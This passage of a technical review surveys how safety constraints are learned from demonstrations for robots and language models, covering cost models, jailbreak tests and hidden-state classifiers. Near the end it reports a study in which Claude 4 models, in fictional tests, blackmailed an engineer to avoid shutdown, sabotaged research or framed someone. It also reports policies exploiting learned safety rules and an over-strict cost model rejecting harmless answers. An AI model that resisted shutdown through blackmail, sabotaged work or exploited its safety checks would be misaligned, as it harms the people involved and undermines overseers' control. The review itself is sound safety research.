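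No method can guarantee the safety of a set larger than the hull without further assumptions. The true constraints might allow only the policies in the hull, in which case all the demonstrations would satisfy them and any policy outside the hull would violate them.

Each side of the hull is a linear inequality, so Lindner and colleagues turn each one into a cost with a budget and pass them all to an ordinary constrained solver. If the assumptions hold and the solver stays within the budgets, there is no unsafe region wrongly treated as safe for it to exploit.

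With finitely many states and actions, the assumption about features can always be satisfied by using features that count how often the policy takes each action in each state. In continuous environments, the designer has to choose the features. If they cover speed and distance to other cars but not pedestrians, a policy inside the hull can still hit a pedestrian.

The method also has to estimate each expert's feature expectations from a limited number of trajectories. To allow for estimation error, a cautious version keeps only policies that would be in the hull for every plausible value of those expectations. With few trajectories, there may be no such policies.

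### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10×10 grids that limited how often an agent could visit certain cells. They compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which turn the demonstrations into a fixed reward penalty. CoCoRL was consistently safe, and its return approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three alternatives reliably learned safe policies. Lindner and colleagues scaled the returns so that the best safe policy scored 1, and they treated any higher return as a sign that the policy had violated a constraint.

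Such returns meet the reward condition for exploitation, but they don't have to come from a false-safe region. A fixed penalty may be too small for a new reward, and sometimes no single penalty works for every reward. Suppose an agent may choose each of two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy picks them equally often. If both actions earn the same reward, this policy is optimal only if their penalties are equal. If the second action earns one point more, its penalty must be exactly one point larger, so no fixed penalty works in both cases. Kim and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to their method, which rescales the learned constraint for each task.

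The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection. The car had to limit how often it exceeded the speed limit, got too close to other vehicles, collided or left the road. In one version, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task was to go straight. In another, the other drivers were more aggressive than in the demonstrations. Every policy that the solver found inside the hull obeyed the true constraints, and returns were high with about 200 demonstrations. The inverse reinforcement learning policies usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

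When the hull was small, the solver occasionally found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller, which stopped before the intersection and earned a return of zero. This was safe in the simulation, but stopping on a highway is dangerous, so a designer has to supply a fallback that is known to be safe independently of the hull.

### The objection that this is only replay

Kim and colleagues object that the method makes the learner replay earlier expert behavior, so the learner can't meaningfully generalize and may do very badly on a new task.

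The grid experiments partly support this. When the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point in a convex hull is always at one of its corners, and each corner is a demonstration. A baseline that stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each new reward performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, even when the goals changed. The hull helped only when the environment's dynamics changed. The stored policies then became unsafe, while CoCoRL found new actions that kept the feature totals within the old limits.

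In the driving test, the car was given only demonstrations of turning but learned to go straight, which the stored policies could not do. This was possible because Lindner and colleagues, for simplicity, used only the four features that define the true constraints, which required knowing in advance that direction was irrelevant to safety. If they had included a feature for going straight, its value would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have excluded any policy that went straight. They say the method also works with all the features but needs more, and more diverse, demonstrations.

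Their theory offers a reply to the objection. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, all rewards are weighted sums of the features, and the experts are optimal, the lost reward shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. Let N be the number of corners of the true safe set. The chance of losing any reward on a new task is at most δ after

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

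demonstrations. For δ = 0.1, this is about 460 demonstrations if the set has 10 corners and about 6,900 if it has 100. The driving test needed far fewer. For imperfect experts, the paper proves convergence too, but the bound can be useless in practice. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9, 100 corners and β = 1 for the expert's rationality, it exceeds 10¹⁸ demonstrations.

The reply shows that replay is enough if experts have demonstrated the best behavior for nearly every task that will come up. It doesn't cover a task outside that distribution, such as the one that starts at the side door. If the features count visits to each cell, the hull excludes every policy that enters C, but it also excludes every policy that starts where no expert has been. The robot would stay at the door, although a safe five-move route exists.

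Kim and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, although their method can generalize further because it searches a set of candidate constraints that the designer considers reasonable. When a new task falls outside the distribution, their policy may violate the constraint, while a policy confined to the hull loses reward or does nothing.

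## Adding evidence outside the demonstrations

A robot that stays at the side door because no expert has been there is safe but useless. Researchers can try to learn more about unfamiliar places instead of keeping the robot away from them. They can simulate the shortcuts an expert declined, collect demonstrations of many tasks, or ask the expert for particular demonstrations. A related method searches for many constraints that fit the same demonstrations. This adds no evidence, but it can show where evidence is missing.

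### Simulated shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues generate examples of forbidden behavior from safe demonstrations alone. They first train a neural network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and create 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the expert's actions. The network predicts where each version would lead. To make the comparison fair, it also predicts where the expert's original actions would lead from the same starting state.

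Each simulated stretch of H steps gets the score

Σ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γᴴ V̂(x_H), summed over h = 0, …, H − 1,

where xₕ and uₕ are the state and action at step h. V̂ is another network, trained on the demonstrations, that estimates how much reward the expert would still collect from the final state. Without this term, a deviation could score well by gaining a little reward now and ending up in a bad position. The method keeps every deviation that scores higher than the expert's replay.

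Under ideal conditions, the earlier lemma about short deviations justifies this rule, because any deviation that beats the expert must contain a forbidden step. Those conditions are exact dynamics, an expert who follows the best safe trajectory, and a perfect V̂, which equals the most reward that can still be collected safely, or −∞ if no safe continuation exists.

The constraint network in this method outputs a number ĉ, which is positive for forbidden states. For each deviation it keeps, training adds the loss

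max( m − (1/H) Σ ĉ(xₕ, uₕ), 0 )²,

where the margin m is 1 for the simulated robots and 2 for the mazes. The loss disappears once the deviation's average rating reaches m. A second loss penalizes positive ratings on the demonstrations and favors constraints under which no small change would improve them.

The lemma shows only that at least one step is forbidden, but the loss raises the ratings of all the steps. In the corridor, a simulated shortcut would raise the ratings of A, B and C, so the robot would probably stay out of C after the side door opened. If only B were dangerous, training would still raise the ratings of A and C just as much as B's, and no demonstration would correct this.

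In the robot tests, 75% to 100% of the states in the deviations were forbidden, so on one robot a quarter of these examples were wrong. On Half-Cheetah, no deviation broke the constraint at its first step, but 83% did at the last, because the robot takes time to reach the wall.

It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from comparing rewards, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the discarded deviations broke the constraint. Actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so an expert action of 0 became −1 or 1 about 62% of the time. Such erratic movement might often break a limit on joint speed even when it earns no extra reward. When the researchers instead kept the top-scoring quarter of the deviations, violations rose on all five robots. This suggests comparing with the expert helps, but the differences were small relative to the variation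 between training runs.

### A model fitted to the same demonstrations

The dynamics model learns only from the expert's steps, so it is least reliable where the constraint network also lacks data. Zhang and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. Errors can also build up over a rollout. If each step enlarged the error by 10%, it would be about ten times as large after 24 steps.

A wrong prediction can make the constraint too strict. Suppose an expert avoids a patch of mud because driving through it is slow, although it is allowed. A model trained without data on mud may predict that the vehicle can cross at full speed. The simulated crossing is then faster than the expert's route, so training marks the mud as forbidden.

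The opposite error can leave a false-safe region in place. If the model wrongly predicts that an unsafe shortcut is slow, no simulated trip through it beats the expert, so the network gets no evidence that the shortcut is unsafe. The reported accuracy does not measure this error because it covers only the deviations that the method kept.

The estimate V̂ has a similar weakness. A car steering toward a tree may not have hit it after 24 steps. Under the lemma, this car's score would be −∞ if a crash had become unavoidable, but V̂ was trained only on experts who were never in that position. It may predict an ordinary reward, and training would then mark the approach to the tree as forbidden. This error at least makes the car more cautious.

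The method also generates its deviations without training a policy against the current constraint, so they are not targeted at the gaps that a policy would find. Kim and colleagues tested a one-round procedure with the same limitation, adapted from the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues. On two tasks with a simulated ant, the resulting policies exceeded the expert's total true cost by 1,958 and 135. After ten rounds of alternating training, the policy for the first task had a lower total true cost than the expert, and the policy for the second exceeded the expert's by 22. But Kim and colleagues had replaced the original sampling procedure with a policy search, so these results do not show how well the original method would have done.

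### Many tasks with one constraint

Demonstrations of other tasks provide real evidence about places that the first expert had no reason to visit. In the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues, each of K tasks has its own known reward and its own demonstrations, but all share the same dynamics and constraint. The learner considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. It trains one policy per task against the current constraint and then chooses a new constraint c that maximizes

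Σ [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ] − R(c),

where J(π, c) is the policy's total cost under c, π_E is the expert for the same task, and R is a regularizer. The sum, which the method scales by the episode length and the number of tasks, covers all tasks and all policies trained so far. A cell that one expert avoids can therefore still count as safe because another expert crosses it.

Kim and colleagues train a network with outputs between 0 and 1, using a target of 1 for states from the policies and −1 for states from the experts. Suppose policies visit a maze cell L times and experts visit it E times. If the network could fit each cell separately, its best output would be (L − E)/(L + E), or zero if that is negative. Their map of the maze forbids cells with an average output above 0.5, which by this formula happens when policies visit more than three times as often as experts.

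If policies visit an open cell 100 times and the expert for that task never does, the output is 1 and the map marks the cell as forbidden. If the data also include 50 visits by an expert on another task, the output falls to 0.33 and the cell is not marked. This is why one network trained on all ten maze tasks recovered the walls, while combinations of ten separate networks did not.

In that experiment, each task had two starting positions. The simulated ant could walk through walls, but each step inside a wall had a true cost of 1. After one round of training, the policies already matched the experts' reward and violations. The ten tasks were the same ones that had supplied the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how the constraint would perform on a new task.

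Lemma 3.3 addresses how many tasks are enough. For each candidate constraint c, let V(c) be the average, over all possible tasks, of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where π is the policy trained under c. The learner can only estimate V(c) from the tasks it has seen. According to the proof, every estimate is within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

K ≥ (2T)² log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

T is the episode length and |F| is the number of candidate constraints. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of a large error for one candidate, then sums these bounds over all candidates.

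The earlier figure of 36 million tasks left out the logarithm. With δ = 5% and a million candidates, the full bound for the same T and ε is about 315 million tasks. A thousand times as many candidates would raise the bound by only about 40%.

The lemma also assumes that the training tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution as new tasks. If 1% of tasks start at the side door, ten random tasks have a 90% chance of including none of them. With 300 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. Once such a task is included, its policy goes through C while its expert takes the five-move route, and this difference gives the network direct evidence that C is forbidden.

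*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses this multi-task approach to learn the constraint from which it builds its safety functions.

### Asking for a particular demonstration

A learner that detects its uncertainty about C can request an expert demonstration from the side door to the goal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates such requests. The method represents the constraint with the kind of Gaussian process described earlier and draws several plausible constraint functions from it. It then finds the point on each function's boundary where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.

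They then choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them would probably press against the obstacle at that point. If the obstacle bulges outward there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. If its edge curves inward, they should lie along the direction in which the constraint function changes fastest. The obstacle's true shape is unknown, so the learner requests both demonstrations.

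The start and goal should be safe under the sampled function and have at least a certain probability of being safe under the Gaussian process. The researchers set this minimum to only 55% for most points and 30% for some. Their printed formula calculates the probability that a point is unsafe, but the text describes it as the probability that the point is safe. An expert who knows the real constraint could refuse an unsafe request, and the refusal would be informative, but the algorithm has no step for handling refusals.

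The table shows the percentage of test points that the learned maps misclassified, compared with maps learned from randomly chosen starts and goals.

| Simulated system and obstacle | Chosen requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| Quadrotor, hourglass | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Point robot, rectangle | 2.4 | 3.1 |

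Most of the extra errors from random requests were near the edges of the obstacles. Qiu and colleagues say their method needs a substantially smaller dataset. They show that its maps were more accurate after the same number of rounds, but they do not report how many random demonstrations would reach the same accuracy. They also tested the method on a real robot arm, where it again made fewer errors, but they reported no percentages because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

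The method requires knowledge of the dynamics and the expert's objective. The researchers did not plan routes with the finished maps, so it is unknown whether a planner would have favored routes through any remaining errors.

Yue and colleagues also collect data where it would reduce errors in the learned cost, but the agent itself gathers the data. One of their two algorithms explores to reduce an upper bound on the error. The other explores only with policies that could still be the best. With both, the agent learns about an action by trying it, so outside a simulator it could break the real constraint.

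### Searching for other constraints that fit

A constraint learner usually returns one constraint, even if many would explain the demonstrations. In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead collect a set of different constraints, using a method they call exploratory inverse constraint learning (ExICL).

Checking a candidate constraint normally requires training a new policy under it. ExICL avoids this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic trajectory by removing the noise in small steps. The model is trained on recordings of experts and non-experts. At each step, ExICL steers the trajectory toward high reward and low cost under the candidate constraint. If the result matches an expert's trajectory, ExICL adds the candidate to the set. If not, it lowers the feasibility of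 the generated trajectory, raises that of the expert's, and repeats the process.

After accepting a constraint, the method searches for another. An extra term in the objective favors constraints that score states and actions differently from those already in the set. In a simple maze, the accepted constraints gave expert trajectories low costs, but their costs for rule-breaking trajectories varied more than those of constraints found by random restarts or by adding noise to a network's weights. On Half-Cheetah, the robot ran different distances under different constraints from the set.

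ExICL also performed well with a single constraint. In a maze with two walls, its average true cost was 0.01 per episode, compared with 1.20 for ICSDICE. Zhao and colleagues ran the maze tests on the original tasks, using constraints found under the strongest pressure to forbid as little as possible, so these results do not show the benefit of having a set of constraints.

The check also depends on what the diffusion model can generate. If the recordings contain nothing like a certain shortcut, the model may never generate it, and a constraint that wrongly allows the shortcut can still pass. The term that favors variety compares constraints only on generated trajectories, so all the constraints in the set could wrongly classify C as safe. An ensemble can fail because of the same kind of shared error.

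### Planning with a set of constraints

ExICL leaves it to the people who deploy the system to choose a constraint. A cautious planner could instead obey every constraint in the set. In the corridor, this planner would avoid all three cells, because each is unsafe in some labeling that fits the demonstration. Its plans are safe if the true constraint is in the set, but in a cluttered environment the constraints together may block every route.

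In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) instead look for routes that are probably safe. They assume that the unsafe region is a combination of boxes, find all such regions that fit the demonstrations, and treat them as equally likely. The planner can then require a route to be safe with a chosen probability. In the side-door task, C is safe in only 43% of the labelings that fit the demonstration, so a planner that required 90% would take the five-move route.

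They tested the approach on a simulated quadrotor with an uncertain obstacle and an uncertain limit on its motors. The quadrotor had too little time to take a route that obeyed every possible constraint. Their planner violated the true constraint 0.54 times on average, compared with 1.30 violations for a planner that obeyed as many randomly sampled constraints as it could and 9.10 for one that avoided only provably unsafe states. In a maze where the quadrotor could sense obstacles two meters away, their planner used about a fifth of the control effort of a planner that obeyed every possible constraint.

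For these tests, the researchers drew the true constraint from the set the planner was using. In a simulation where the true constraint was missing from the set, a robot arm hit a box that none of the constraints included. The learner corrected its error only after this collision. No single box could explain both the contact and the earlier demonstrations, so the learner added a second box and planned a wider route.

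The same probability calculation would not work directly with ExICL's set of constraints. ExICL searches for constraints that differ from those it has found, so a far-fetched constraint can count as much as a plausible one. C is not 95% likely to be safe just because 19 of 20 constraints allow it. The set is more useful for finding differences between constraints that an expert could settle. In the corridor, a single demonstration from the side door to the goal would show whether C is safe.

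### What each method assumes and who takes the risk

All four methods require a known reward or objective. The table shows their other main assumptions and whether collecting the evidence could violate the real constraint.

| Method | Other main assumptions | Risk of a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues | A near-optimal expert and a dynamics model that works beyond the demonstrations | None while learning the constraint |
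| Many tasks, Kim and colleagues | One shared constraint, and new tasks from the same distribution | None with a simulator, but real if the policies train on a physical robot |
| Requested demonstrations, Qiu and colleagues | Known dynamics and locally optimal demonstrations | Low if the expert can recognize and refuse unsafe requests |
| Set of constraints, Zhao and colleagues | Non-expert recordings that include the tempting shortcuts | Possible when someone makes those recordings |

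Simulated shortcuts are the easiest evidence to collect safely, but they can only provide evidence that a state is unsafe. Demonstrations of other tasks and requested demonstrations can also establish that an unfamiliar place is safe, so they can permit safe routes as well as rule out dangerous ones. To combine the two kinds of evidence, a simulator could find unfamiliar shortcuts that would earn the robot more reward, and an expert could then demonstrate tasks that show which ones are allowed.

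None of the four papers tests its constraints on a task like the one at the side door, where a new reward leads the policy into a place that training never established as safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept the original tasks, Kim and colleagues reused their training tasks, and Qiu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the map. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that the methods improve a learned constraint than that they prevent a policy from exploiting it.

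## Can safety rules be learned from behavior alone?

The lack of a test like the side-door task leaves room for a more general doubt. A skeptic could argue that behavior is the wrong material for a safety rule, however good the learning method is:

1. Safe behavior shows what is permitted and gives only indirect evidence of what is forbidden.
2. A policy that is better than the demonstrators at finding reward will reach situations they never faced.
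3. A learned rule is least reliable in those situations.
4. A rule that was enough to contain the demonstrators may therefore fail to contain the policy.

### How far each step holds

Demonstrations can provide strong indirect evidence of a safety rule. If the learner knows the reward and the available alternatives, a single detour that earns the expert a lower reward can prove that something on the shorter route is forbidden. Rules are harder to learn when the expert gives up no reward by following them. Drivers don't park on railway tracks, but few of them would gain anything by parking there, so recordings of their driving don't show them giving up a reward to avoid it.

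Demonstrations also give limited evidence of what is permitted. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the gap merging cars need, for example, depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather. A recording of a safe merge with a five-meter gap shows only that five meters is enough in the recorded conditions. If the network's inputs leave out the weather, training on this recording will also raise the score of a five-meter gap in the rain.

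Even a perfect optimizer will score no higher than the expert if the expert already takes the best safe route and the learned rule blocks every unsafe shortcut. It can score higher by entering states the demonstrations don't cover if the task changes, the rule has a gap, or the demonstrators were imperfect. A human race driver, for example, brakes early to allow for slow reactions. A computer with faster reactions can safely brake later, so it will reach combinations of speed and position that no human recording covers, even on the same track.

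Many systems have narrower jobs. A warehouse robot that carries boxes between the same shelves every day may never encounter a change like a newly opened side door. Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers this kind of work, where new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

Some rules also extrapolate well because they are simple. Suppose the rule is known to be a single speed limit, and the learner estimates it as the highest demonstrated speed. If the true limit is 40 meters per second and the top speeds in 99 recordings are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the estimate will average 39.6. The estimate is never too loose, though it can be too strict, and it applies to any policy on any road.

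A learner may not be able to identify a safety rule from behavior alone unless it is given the rule's form in advance. Suppose the real rule is that a car must be able to stop within the distance its driver can see. A car going 39.6 meters per second and braking at 8 meters per second squared needs 98 meters to stop, which is safe on a clear day but not in fog with 50 meters of visibility. If all the recordings come from clear days, they may fit a fixed speed limit of 39.6 meters per second as well as they fit the real rule.

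Other safeguards can prevent harm when the learned rule is wrong, especially if they rely on different evidence. A radar sensor with an emergency brake can stop a robot in front of a wall that is missing from its learned map. But it can't enforce a rule against entering an occupied bedroom, because the doorway is physically clear.

A good enough optimizer will therefore not always defeat a rule learned from behavior. The speed limit is one exception. The ant's wall constraint is another, and Anwar and colleagues tested it by transferring it to a different robot.

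If a policy can gain reward in a situation that the demonstrations don't show to be either safe or unsafe, the demonstrations can't show that the learned safety rule is correct there. Protection has to come from something else, such as knowing the rule's form, gathering more evidence, restricting the policy to familiar behavior, or adding a separate safeguard. This is true for any optimizer, but a stronger one is more likely to find such a situation.

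The demonstrators were obeying the real rule, and they would have behaved just as safely if the learned rule had forbidden nothing. The learned rule therefore did not restrain them, and its permitting all their behavior is no evidence that it can restrain a policy that can gain reward by breaking it.

### Cost models trained on human judgments

Developers of language models also teach safety through examples, but they have evidence that most constraint learners lack, because people can read an answer and label it as harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used such labels to train a cost model. Workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model C learned from the harmlessness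 rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's training loss is:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ C(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other two terms push the cost of a harmful answer above zero and the cost of a harmless one below zero.

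The language model then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below −d, where d is a margin the designer chooses. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in constrained reinforcement learning for robots. Because the limit applies to the average, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. With d = 1, a model could give nine answers with a cost of −5 for every answer with a cost of 20 and still meet the limit, since the average is −2.5.

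In each of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues collected human labels for the current model's answers and trained a new cost model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%. This resembles the alternating training of a constraint network but uses better evidence, because a person judged each answer. A constraint network lowers the score of a state because the policy went there and the expert did not. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same searches, however, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

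Later work changed how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a limit that holds with high probability, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing its weights. Both still depend on a learned cost model to identify what is harmful.

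In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested the original cost model on the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. It accepted only 94 answers, and human reviewers found 8 of those unsafe. It also rejected most of the safe answers. A second cost model, which the researchers trained themselves, accepted 714 answers that the reviewers confirmed as safe. The original model accepted only 86 safe answers, so it must have rejected at least 628 safe ones.

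Pandit and colleagues blame this strictness partly on sensitivity to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, the original model rated an answer as unsafe even though the answer only advised calling a locksmith or waiting. They also blame the rankings, because the ranking term raises the cost of the less safe answer even when both answers are harmless. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

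The researchers also tested both policies on 120 new jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. By the second cost model's scores, the Safe RLHF policy gave unsafe answers to 98 of them and the researchers' own policy to 14. But they had trained their policy against that cost model, so its count would also be low if it had learned to exploit the model's errors. In human comparisons on a broader set of prompts, their policy won 59% of the time on harmlessness, counting ties as half.

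The human verdicts on the 1,000 prompts allow a rough check for exploitation. If a policy exploits a cost model, the model should wrongly accept more answers from that policy than from another. The second cost model wrongly accepted fewer answers from the policy trained against it (56) than from the Safe RLHF policy (72). Experiments with reward-model ensembles showed that strong optimization can exploit learned scores, but there is no sign of it here. The training penalized moving far from the original language model, which may have limited how much the policy could exploit the cost model.

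The Safe RLHF policy may therefore have failed on jailbreaks for another reason. Its cost model was so strict that it might have rejected many of those harmful answers, but training had adjusted the policy's behavior on other prompts. In the side-door task, the reward leads the policy into a false-safe region, whereas in a jailbreak a person creates the unfamiliar situation, often after searching for one that works.

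### Boundaries inside a language model

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called hidden states. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies safety constraints to these states. It builds on Lindner and colleagues, who used the convex hull of safe behavior as the permitted set. Two of the three language models Chen, As and Krause tested have hidden states with 4,096 numbers. Computing a convex hull in that many dimensions is impractical because the time required can grow as the number of examples raised to the power of 2,048.

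Chen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labeled safe and unsafe examples. It turns a hidden state into features f and accepts the state only if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each inequality defines a flat boundary with a learned direction φₖ and threshold ξₖ. Together, the boundaries enclose a region called a polytope. The method lacks the hull's guarantee because boundaries drawn between safe and unsafe examples can also enclose states that resemble neither.

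If a hidden state falls outside the polytope while the model is writing, the method looks for the smallest change that brings it inside before the model continues. Chen and colleagues trained the boundaries on examples from the three most successful of their standard attacks and tested them on nine attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. These averages include the three attacks used in training, so they overstate how well the boundaries work against unfamiliar attacks.

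An ordinary neural classifier was better than the polytope at telling safe examples from unsafe ones, with 97% accuracy against 91% on Llama2-7B. Yet it gave weaker protection when the researchers used it to correct hidden states. The correction step optimizes against the learned constraint by searching for the smallest change that the classifier labels safe. A more flexible classifier may give that label to more changes that don't make the answer safer, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also found that their own method could make Ministral-8B's answers incoherent under many attacks. An incoherent answer probably counts as a failed attack, which may account for part of the improvement on that model.

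*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai et al., 2026) found that two flat boundaries were usually enough for each category of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, the classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on data similar to the training data. The researchers left attacks to later work. The simplicity of a two-boundary rule helps it extrapolate only if the features it uses keep their meaning in new situations.

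Features that work on familiar prompts can fail on new ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven language models, using one collection of harmful prompts at a time. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but recognized only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of the harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the classifiers correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them. The classifiers had learned how harmful requests are usually worded, so they tended to miss harmful requests with new wording and flag harmless ones with familiar wording.

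In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) report better results with broader training data. They used 13 collections of prompts and tested each classifier on a collection left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score on HarmBench, one of the collections Wang and colleagues had used, rose from 81% to 91% when the researchers added an instruction asking the language model to classify the request. The instruction raised the average score across the collections by up to about 4 percentage points. It worked about as well with the labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign".

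Wang and colleagues' classifiers for the same size of Llama 3.1 recognized at most 29% of the HarmBench prompts, but the two studies measured different things. David and Fomin's score is the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. If every harmful prompt scored 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, the ranking would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt. The threshold may therefore explain some of the failures Wang and colleagues found, and David and Fomin's broader training data probably helped their score too. Even so, David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which ranking scores were 8 to 16 points lower on unseen collections than on familiar ones.

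### Teaching actions and teaching reasons

Thin coverage in the training data affects the language model's own behavior as well as the classifiers that monitor it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took publicly available versions of three language models that lacked the usual safeguards and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. With standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that were rare in the training data, compared with 16.5% in common categories.

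The researchers then presented the pairs in three stages, in order of difficulty. They treated a pair as easy if the model's answer before training already resembled the safe one. Training on the same data in this order greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers, to 7.5% in rare categories and 4.4% in common ones, but the models were still about 1.7 times as likely to give a harmful answer in a rare category. Deliberate searches for weaknesses also still often worked, although the average success rate of five types of jailbreak attack fell from 37% to 21%.

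In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on the right actions with training on the reasons for them. They worked on a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took drastic actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had a similar incentive to misbehave but did not. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. When the answers in the training data also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Every transcript in both sets showed the right action, so the further improvement came from the rest of the answers.

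Training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which looked for misconduct in other situations. The training was risky because it kept the test from detecting a problem without doing much to fix that problem elsewhere.

Training on ethical advice generalized better than training on cases like the test. In the advice dataset, the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, but never faced one itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, the same level reached with 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader audit.

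Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the advice also differed from the test-like cases in subject and format. The researchers do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior in other situations. Since they did not optimize a policy against a frozen cost model, their results concern how training carries over to new situations rather than constraint exploitation.

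None of these language models learned safety from safe behavior alone. Dai and colleagues used human judgments of harmful answers, and Chen and colleagues used labeled unsafe examples. Kutasov and colleagues used written principles and explanations, and their models had already learned from large amounts of human text. A constraint network trained on a robot's safe trajectories has none of this information, so the fact that teaching Claude reasons worked is not evidence that such a network could infer reasons from trajectories.

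In the corridor, the expert's detour doesn't show whether the robot must avoid C only when it comes from the start or also when it comes through the side door. Knowing the reason for the detour could settle this. If a designer specified that the robot must avoid any floor too weak to carry it, and C had such a floor, the robot would have to avoid C in both cases. But it would still need to recognize a weak floor, and a network trained to do that could also make mistakes.
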